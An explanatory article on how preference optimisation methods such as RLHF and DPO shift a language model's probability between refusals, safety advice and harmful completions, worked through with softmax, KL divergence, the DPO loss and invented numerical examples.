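# How preference optimisation shifts probability between refusals and harmful completions

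## A model's answers as a probability distribution

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. For each prompt, a developer supplies two answers and marks one as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers use the method to make models more useful and to make them decline dangerous requests. For dangerous requests, training is meant to shift probability from harmful answers to refusals and safety advice, but sometimes it does the opposite.

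A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and the software that runs it draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a refusal on one try and a full reply on the next.

### From tokens to answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can produce. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a small model from the Chinese company Bilibili and call its vocabulary of 65,029 tokens compact.

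Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, divide a language model into two parts. A neural network turns the prompt, plus whatever the model has written so far, into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. A matrix then converts the hidden embedding into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so one more step has to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. That step is the softmax:

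$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token, and therefore every answer, a probability above zero.

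The model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. For example, suppose the prompt is "How can I read my flatmate's diary without her finding out?" and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.3 as the first token, "can't" 0.4 after "I", and "help" 0.5 after "I can't". The three-token answer "I can't help" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. These numbers are invented, and a real answer also ends with a stop token, which adds one more factor.

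Researchers nearly always work with the logarithm of this number. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log probability of the answer is

$$\ln 0.3 + \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.5 = -1.20 - 0.92 - 0.69 = -2.81$$

For a three-token answer, either the product of the probabilities or the sum of their logarithms will do. For an answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer using the usual 32-bit number format would round to zero. The log probability of the same answer is −138.6, which the format can store easily. The sum also shows what each token contributes, and the difference between two log probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, which is useful because preference training works on ratios.

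### Four classes of answer

Safety depends on the total probability of all the answers that do the same thing. A refusal, for example, can be worded in thousands of ways, and it hardly matters which wording the model uses. A response class is a set of answers that do the same thing, and its probability mass is the sum of their probabilities for a given prompt. For the diary prompt, the classes might look like this.

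| Response class | What the answer does | Example | Probability mass (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines, and offers nothing else | "I can't help." | 0.20 |
| Safety advice | Withholds the harmful content but offers a warning, help or a safe alternative | "Reading it in secret could cost you her trust. If something worries you, here is a way to bring it up." | 0.15 |
| Harmful completion | Supplies what the prompt asks for | An explanation of how to get at the diary and hide the traces | 0.60 |
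| Other | None of these | "Many people keep a diary." | 0.05 |

The probabilities of the four classes add up to 1. If training lowers the probability of harmful completions by 0.50, the other three classes must gain a total of 0.50, but this constraint doesn't determine how the gain is divided among them. Likewise, when refusals lose probability, some other answers must gain it.

A class of answers can be likely even when each answer in it is very unlikely. Any particular harmful completion of 200 tokens may have a probability like the 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ above, while the class as a whole has a probability of 0.60. Nobody can add up the probabilities in such a class one by one, because the vocabulary of Li and colleagues allows about 275 trillion strings of just three tokens. Researchers instead estimate each class's probability, such as the refusal rate, by sampling answers and sorting them into classes.

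Sorting answers requires a rule for mixed ones, most commonly a warning followed by the harmful instructions. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts an answer as compliance if it contains usable harmful help, even if it also contains a warning or refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, uses the same rule. Both also have a separate class for other answers, such as repetitive or off-topic text. Harmful completions can therefore fall without an equal rise in refusals, for example when a damaged model writes gibberish.

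For safe answers, the published labels are coarser than the four classes. Both schemes use "refusal" for bare refusals and for answers that redirect the user to something harmless. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to different kinds of refusal, has finer labels. It distinguishes direct refusals, refusals that give reasons, and redirections, and adds "partial compliance" for answers that seem cooperative but stay deliberately vague.

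The difference between a bare refusal and safety advice matters in practice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that training a model only to comply or refuse makes it brittle. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered one prompt but flatly refused another that asked for the same technical information in different words. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the answer more than the user's apparent intent, and even a refusal should include a brief reason and constructive alternatives. In the table's terms, the aim is to put probability on safety advice rather than on bare refusals.

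### The stages of training

A model acquires its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. These models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages, one on data chosen for skills such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training in how to behave as an assistant.

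Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts. An example answer can be a refusal, so a model often declines many harmful requests before preference training begins. SFT doesn't use examples of bad answers, so answers the developer dislikes lose probability only because the example answers gain it.

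Preference training also uses bad examples. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the diary prompt, the chosen answer might be "I can't help" and the rejected one "Check her drawer". If the model gives these probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 (again invented), the margin, which is the log probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, is −2.81 + 3.91 = 1.10. This is the logarithm of 3, because the chosen answer is three times as likely. Training is designed to widen the margin. But the pair contains only two of trillions of possible answers, and whether the probabilities of other refusals and harmful completions shift in the same way depends on how the model generalises.

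There are two main ways to train a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF and proposes the other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same goal but uses no reward model or new answers. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers in each pair, compared with those from an earlier copy of the model.

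That earlier copy is the reference model, the model as it was before preference training, usually straight after SFT. It stays frozen while the trained model changes. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using it in RLHF. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and a language model trained only to maximise the score could end up producing just a few high-scoring answers.

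### How far a model has moved

To hold the trained model near the reference model, a developer needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: draw answers from the trained model, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and average. As a formula, with $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer:

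$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree on every answer, and positive otherwise.

A case with two outcomes shows how it behaves. Take the invented masses from the table and lump everything except harmful completions together as "safe". The reference model then gives 0.60 to harmful completions and 0.40 to safe answers. Suppose that training moves these to 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is

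$$0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.60} + 0.90 \ln \frac{0.90}{0.40} = -0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55$$

The divergence over whole answers would be at least this large, because it would also include changes within each group, such as a switch from one wording of a refusal to another.

The measure is not symmetrical, and swapping the two models in the same example gives 0.75. In the order used in training, with the trained model first, the measure stays fairly small when the trained model abandons a kind of answer. Reducing the probability of harmful completions to zero would give only ln(1/0.40) = 0.92. The measure is large when the trained model takes up answers that the reference model almost never gives. If safe answers had started at 0.01, moving all the probability to them would give ln(1/0.01) = 4.61. So a model that already refuses now and then is much easier to turn into one that refuses reliably, and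 a good part of what SFT does is supply that starting probability.

In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus a constant, beta, times the KL divergence. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that this core recipe has changed little over the years. However, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 to allow freer updates, and report that this did not destabilise training.

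### Preference pairs in current training

Many open models of 2025 and 2026 have a DPO stage, but developers place it at different points in training. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after it. The DPO stage can be short. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model, describes one with 140 updates of 128 pairs each, or just under 18,000 pairs.

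The clearest use of preference pairs to train refusals is in the Bilibili model. Li and colleagues built safety pairs in which the chosen answer was a refusal. These belonged to a set of more than 100,000 pairs that also covered writing and instruction following.

The pairs for Olmo 3 are less direct. For most prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B. The idea is that a model learns more from the contrast than from the good answer alone. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter development model with an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further SFT on the strong model's answers lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weak one, raised it to 72.9. For the Instruct models, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. About a tenth of the 259,922 Instruct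 prompts come from safety datasets. But choosing answers by the strength of the model that wrote them does not determine their response class, because both models may refuse a harmful prompt or both may comply.

The safety scores at each stage are consistent with this. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score barely changed, from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO, while the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The 7-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning, rose from 65.8 to 67.7. Bhalla and colleagues trained models on the same public preference data and found them easier to jailbreak (trick into harmful answers) than the SFT model they started from. These results show that a DPO stage can leave a model less safe, but they provide little evidence about the effect of pairs designed for refusal, since most of the pairs concern mathematics, code and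 general chat.

Closed models are harder to classify. OpenAI offers customers DPO for adapting its models, and the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service on GPT-4.1 mini. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's own safety training of GPT-5 as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A harmful completion with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low.

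## Calculating how far the probabilities should move

The standard objective of preference training, the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Anyone who has the reference model's probabilities and a reward for every answer can calculate the optimal new probabilities before training. Trained models only approximate this solution, but it gives a target to compare them with, and the DPO loss follows from it.

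### The ideal distribution

Take a single prompt $x$ and write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Beta sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the problem in a few lines. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one sum turns the objective into

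$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators are all positive, like probabilities, but they don't add up to 1. Call their sum $Z(x)$. Dividing each of them by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

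The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective has its only maximum at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Each answer's new probability is therefore its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as an "exponential tilt" of the starting model. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it.

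For two answers, or two classes of answers, the odds form is easier to use:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels, so the odds between A and B depend only on their own rewards and starting probabilities. The formula also holds for classes of answers when all the answers in a class have the same reward, because the same multiplier then applies to each answer's probability and therefore to the sum of those probabilities.

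### An example with four classes

Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful prompt 80% of the time, and the developer rewards safety advice slightly more than bare refusal. All the numbers here are invented.

| Response class | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal at beta 0.5 | Ideal at beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.471 |
| Safety advice | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.381 | 0.524 |
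| Harmful completion | 0.80 | −1 | 0.075 | 0.0013 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.0043 |

At beta 0.5 the multipliers are $e^{2} = 7.39$, $e^{2.4} = 11.02$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^0 = 1$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.739, 0.551, 0.108 and 0.050, which sum to 1.448. Dividing by this sum gives the fourth column, apart from rounding. In the odds form, the refusal-to-harm odds start at 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. The reward gap of 2 multiplies them by $e^4 = 54.6$, giving 6.8.

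At beta 0.5, the ideal distribution scores 0.19, which is higher than the obvious alternatives. Leaving the model unchanged scores −0.64, the average reward of the reference model. Moving all the probability to safety advice gives the highest reward, 1.2, but the divergence penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.05) = 1.50 reduces the score to −0.30.

Halving beta cuts the probability of harmful completions by a factor of about 60, but it also lowers the probability of bare refusals from 0.510 to 0.471. Refusals gain probability from harmful completions but lose more to safety advice, which has a slightly higher reward, and that difference matters more as beta falls. As beta approaches zero, nearly all the probability ends up on safety advice. A developer who counted only bare refusals could therefore see the count fall as the model became safer.

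The developer can also start from target odds and solve for beta. To get a thousand refusals for every harmful completion, the odds of refusal must rise from 0.125 to 1,000, a factor of 8,000. The reward gap divided by beta must then equal ln 8,000, or about 8.99, so a gap of 2 requires a beta of about 0.22.

### What the ideal solution leaves in place

Any answer that starts with a nonzero probability still has one after optimisation, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward. At $\beta = 0.25$, harmful completions keep a probability of 0.0013, or about 1 in 790. A sample of a thousand answers to the prompt would have a 72% chance of including at least one harmful completion.

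Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, connect this property to the slope of the KL penalty near zero. The penalty becomes infinitely steep as an answer's probability approaches zero, so restoring a tiny amount of probability to an answer that had none always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. A penalty based on the squared relative change in each probability has a finite slope at zero, so its best solution can give a badly rewarded answer zero probability.

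An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The softmax rules out exact zeros, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that if a behaviour is too rare after SFT, later training almost surely can't instil it without damaging other capabilities.

When all the answers in a class have the same reward, the formula also leaves their relative proportions unchanged. If one harmful completion was ten times as likely as another before training, it is still ten times as likely afterwards, although both have become rare. When the ideal model does comply, it therefore gives the same harmful answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Because the proportions within each class don't change, the divergence calculated from the four classes equals the divergence over whole answers.

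Real rewards vary within a class, and the completions with the highest rewards then account for most of the class's probability. Suppose that a reward model mistakes one in 80 harmful completions (0.01 of their total probability of 0.80) for refusals and gives them a reward of 1. At beta 0.25, this error makes the ideal probability of harmful completions about 36 times as high, raising it from 0.0013 to 0.046, and the misjudged completions account for 97% of that probability.

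Reward for unrelated qualities can have a similar effect. Bhalla and colleagues show that when a reward sums terms for statistically independent qualities, each term adds to the exponent and so contributes its own multiplier. For instance, at beta 0.25, a bonus of 0.5 for a friendly tone multiplies the weight of every friendly answer, including harmful completions, by $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

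So far the rewards have been known. In practice a developer has only comparisons, and needs a model of how these depend on rewards. The usual choice comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

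where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. With the rewards in the table, judges would prefer a refusal to a harmful completion 88% of the time and safety advice to a refusal 55% of the time. The comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, but this is no obstacle, since adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the ideal distribution either.

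Rafailov and colleagues avoid fitting a reward model to these probabilities by running the solution in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference of rewards, and the difference is all that Bradley-Terry requires. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains only the two models. DPO replaces the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi$, and adjusts it to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

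$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The expression in the large brackets is beta times the change in the margin since the start of training. It starts at zero, where the loss is ln 2 = 0.69, and the loss falls as the margin widens.

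The argument that preference optimisation leads to the ideal distribution rests on four assumptions. The reference model must give every answer some probability, which the softmax guarantees. The trained model must be flexible enough to represent any distribution, which a real network may not be, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers. There must be enough comparisons to determine the differences in reward between answers. Finally, the judges' preferences must fit the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards.

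Preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, even when the judges rank the answers consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test based on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that judges prefer one answer to another. For any three answers, the test adds the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Preferences fit Bradley-Terry only if this sum is zero for every three answers.

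Suppose, as in the example, that judges prefer safety advice to a refusal 55% of the time and a refusal to a harmful completion 88% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.2 and 2.0. Under a reward model they add, so the log-odds of preferring safety advice to a harmful completion must be 2.2, which corresponds to 90%. If judges instead prefer safety advice to a harmful completion 99% of the time, the log-odds are 4.6, and no set of rewards can reproduce all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this error, because any method that gives each answer a single score has the same limitation.

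Bradley-Terry also gives the rewards a definite scale, so we can calculate how large a shift the usual values of beta in DPO imply. Rafailov and colleagues use a beta of 0.1 by default, and Pipano and colleagues use 0.01, which they call a standard choice for their setting. With the example's rewards and a beta of 0.1, the ideal probability of harmful completions is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, although judges prefer a refusal only 88% of the time. When beta is this low, the learning rate and the length of training probably limit the shift more than beta does.

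### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss for a pair depends on the two answers' probabilities only through their ratio, so it doesn't determine either probability on its own. The following two possible training results (again invented) illustrate this for a single refusal and a single harmful completion, with reference probabilities of 0.10 and 0.80.

| | Refusal | Harmful completion | Everything else | Refusal-to-harm ratio | DPO loss at beta 0.1 |
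|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| First result | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Second result | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 10 | 0.50 |

In both results, the ratio has risen from 0.125 to 10, a factor of 80, so the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.1 \times \ln 80) = -\ln \sigma(0.44) = 0.50$. The first model refuses nine times out of ten. The second refuses less often than the reference model did and puts 0.978 of its probability on answers outside the pair. Those answers could be excellent safety advice, gibberish, or harmful completions in different words. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen answers while the loss improves.

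RLHF's objective would give the first model a higher score than the second. If refusals have a reward of 1, harmful completions −1 and everything else 0, then at beta 0.1 the first model scores 0.63 and the second −0.20. The second scores lower because it receives almost no reward and has moved further from the reference model, with a divergence of 2.19 against 1.76.

Beta therefore controls less in DPO than its origin suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO restrains the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from its reference value. The same is true of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that aims for a fixed change in the margin.

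Pipano and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They change the original objective so that the KL penalty applies only to the answers in the preference data, and they derive exactly the same DPO loss. The loss is therefore equally consistent with an objective that constrains the whole distribution and one that leaves all other answers unconstrained.

The two objectives can have very different solutions. In the four-class example at beta 0.5, if each class is a single answer and the data contain only the refusal and the harmful completion, their ideal probabilities under the full penalty are 0.510 and 0.075. With the restricted penalty, the solution by Pipano and colleagues gives 0.025 and 0.0036. The ratio is 6.8 in both cases. The restricted solution puts the remaining 0.97 on safety advice, which has the highest reward of the answers outside the pair. Minimising the loss on this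 pair gives no reason to expect this good outcome, because the preference data contain no information about the reward for safety advice.

This fall in refusals is not specific to the chosen numbers. Pipano and colleagues prove that, under the restricted objective, every answer in the data drops to at most 37% of its reference probability whenever some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high. Such an answer almost always exists, because the data contain only two answers per prompt and there are trillions of alternatives.

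### Why finite pairs leave the answer open

The ideal solution is unique because it depends on the reward and reference probability of every possible answer. Enough comparisons could supply the same information. Three independent ratios determine four probabilities that add up to 1. In the example at beta 0.5, the ideal probabilities of safety advice, harmful completions and other answers are 0.746, 0.147 and 0.068 times that of refusal. Adding 1 for refusal gives a total of about 1.96, so the probability of refusal is 1/1.96 = 0.510, and multiplying this by each ratio gives the other probabilities. With only the refusal-to-harm ratio, infinitely many distributions fit. In general, the comparisons have to connect every answer to every other, directly or through a chain.

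*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. It expresses the expected loss, up to a constant, as a sum over pairs of answers. Each term measures how far the model's preference probability is from the true one, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the data include every pair and the rewards can take any value, the loss reaches its minimum only when all the preference probabilities are correct. A pair that never appears has zero weight, so getting its probability wrong doesn't increase the loss.

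Theoretical work often avoids this problem by assuming that every answer has some chance of appearing in a comparison. Under that assumption, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that IPO has a unique solution, and they give a parallel result for DPO. They also observe that when preferences fit Bradley-Terry, the solution for certain objectives doesn't depend on how often each answer appears. When preferences don't fit, the choice of answers to compare can change the solution.

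Another formula makes the role of the data more visible. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the DPO loss has its minimum where

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

with $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the frequencies of an answer among the chosen and the rejected answers. It holds whether or not preferences fit Bradley-Terry. An answer that is three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 9 at beta 0.5 and by 59,049 at beta 0.1. For an answer that appears in neither group, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no value at all.

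Safety data usually contain only a few pairs per prompt, and the refusal is always the chosen answer and the harmful completion the rejected one. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation. If judges always prefer one answer to another, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference in reward, and the ideal probability of the rejected answer becomes zero at any beta. The guarantee that every answer keeps some probability doesn't apply here, because it holds only for finite rewards.

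Fisch and colleagues then consider a dataset in which no answer occurs in more than one pair, and a model that can set the probability of each answer separately. In this setting, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all the rejected answers approach zero and the chosen ones keep some probability, however small. The possible end points include models that put almost all their probability on answers absent from the data. They note that beta can slow the approach to these end points but can't change them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly concludes from the loss itself that training can minimise it by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

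The loss can even be lower for a useless model than for a good one. An example with invented numbers again starts from probabilities of 0.10 for the refusal and 0.80 for the harmful completion, with a beta of 0.1. The loss is 0.34 for a model that gives the refusal a probability of 0.999 and the harmful completion 0.001, but 0.003 for a model that gives them probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³⁰.

A real network can't set each probability separately, so the analysis by Fisch and colleagues describes what the loss permits rather than what a typical training run produces. Rafailov and colleagues came close to the intended result in one early test. They trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL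 divergence, beating even a reinforcement learning algorithm that had direct access to the classifier. The training pairs were sampled continuations, so they probably covered much of what the model was likely to write. A safety dataset with one fixed refusal and one fixed harmful completion per prompt covers far less.

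## What a training step does, answer by answer and token by token

Many different models can have a low DPO loss, so the model that training produces depends on the steps taken to get there. Each step uses a batch of preference pairs to compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, scales this distance.

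### The gradient of the DPO loss

Write $u$ for beta times the change in the margin since the start of training, so that the DPO loss for a pair is $-\ln \sigma(u)$. The logistic function has the slope $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$. The reference model's probabilities are constants and contribute nothing further to the gradient. A step on one pair therefore changes the parameters θ by

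$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \beta\, \big(1-\sigma(u)\big) \Big[ \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_l \mid x) \Big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the change SFT would make if it trained on the chosen answer. The second is the change it would make for the rejected answer, with the sign reversed. A DPO step therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with the same weight, $\beta(1-\sigma(u))$, on both.

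This weight shrinks as the margin grows, approaching zero but never reaching it. At the start, $u$ is zero and $1-\sigma(u)$ is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.25 when $u$ reaches ln 3, which at a beta of 0.1 means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A pair can therefore keep changing the model long after the refusal has become the more probable answer.

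Since $u$ measures only the change from the reference model, the starting probabilities don't affect the initial weight. A harmful completion that the reference model almost never writes starts with the same weight as one it writes half the time. In SFT, by contrast, the upward push on the example answer fades as that answer becomes nearly certain.

Beta appears twice in the weight, with opposite effects. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) points out that a larger beta strengthens the push on pairs that the model ranks worse than the reference model did, and weakens it once the model ranks them sufficiently better. For example, the weight starts at 0.25 for a beta of 0.5 and at 0.05 for a beta of 0.1. After the margin has grown by 10, the weights are 0.003 and 0.027 respectively. The larger beta keeps the model near the reference because it gives bigger steps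 at first and almost none later.

### Answers of one token

The simplest case has answers of a single token and a separate, freely adjustable logit for each. From the softmax formula, a small rise in a token's own logit raises its log probability at the rate $1-p_i$, while a rise in another token's logit lowers it at the rate $p_j$. In vector form, the gradient of $\ln p_i$ is $e_i - p$, where $p$ lists all the probabilities and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For a preference pair, the difference between the two gradients is

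$$(e_w - p) - (e_l - p) = e_w - e_l$$

The list of probabilities cancels, so the step raises the logit of the chosen token, lowers the logit of the rejected token by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged.

Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.10 to a refusal, 0.80 to a harmful completion and 0.10 to everything else. Training then raises the refusal's logit by 1 and lowers the harmful completion's by 1, and repeats this step twice. These numbers are invented, and real steps are much smaller.

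| | Refusal | Harmful completion | Other | Total before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| After one move | 0.408 | 0.442 | 0.150 | 0.666 |
| After two moves | 0.780 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.947 |
| After three moves | 0.935 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 2.148 |

The first move multiplies the refusal's 0.10 by $e$, giving 0.272, and divides the harmful completion's 0.80 by $e$, giving 0.294. "Other" stays at 0.10. The three numbers sum to 0.666, and dividing each by this total gives the second row.

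"Other" gains probability at first, although training never changes its logit. The harmful completion starts out much more probable than the refusal, so lowering its logit shrinks the softmax denominator by more than raising the refusal's logit increases it. Once the refusal is the more probable of the two, the denominator grows and "other" loses probability. For a small move of size $s$, the log probability of "other" changes by $s$ times the difference between the harmful completion's probability and the refusal's. The probability of "other" therefore peaks, at about 0.150, when the two are equal. It returns to exactly 0.10 when they have swapped values, with 0.80 on the refusal and 0.10 on the harmful completion.

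A developer who sampled the model after the first move would find more answers of other kinds than before, and could mistake this temporary stage for a side effect of the method. Fixing each move at 1 is also a slight simplification, because at a beta of 0.1 the shrinking weight would make the second move about 10% smaller than the first.

In this setting, the chosen answer always gains probability and the rejected one always loses it, so likelihood displacement can't occur.

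### Where two longer answers part

In a longer answer, each token's context is the prompt plus the part of the answer before that token. In this example, the prompt is again the diary prompt, the chosen answer is "I can't help", and the rejected answer is "I would check her drawer". To keep the example simple, each word is one token and each context has its own adjustable logits.

| Answer so far | Next token in chosen answer | Next token in rejected answer | Effect on the logits |
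|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | I | I | None, because the pushes cancel |
| I | can't | would | "can't" rises, "would" falls, the rest stay put |
| I can't | help | – | "help" rises, all others fall |
| I would | – | check | "check" falls, all others rise |

The two pushes cancel completely on the shared opening "I". Where the texts diverge, the pushes act in the same context on different tokens, so the calculation is the same as for one-token answers. After that, the texts have no context in common, and each push acts alone. The push up changes the logits after "I can't" by $s(e_w - p)$, and the push down changes those after "I would" by $-s(e_l - p)$. The two lists of probabilities $p$ can't cancel because they now belong to different contexts.

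Refusals are typically shorter than harmful completions, so when the refusal is the preferred answer, training lowers token probabilities in more contexts than it raises them. Suppose a refusal has 10 tokens, a harmful completion has 200, and they differ from the first token on. The two answers share a context only at the first token, where training raises the probability of the refusal's token and lowers that of the completion's. After that, there are 9 contexts where training only raises a token's probability and 199 where it only lowers one.

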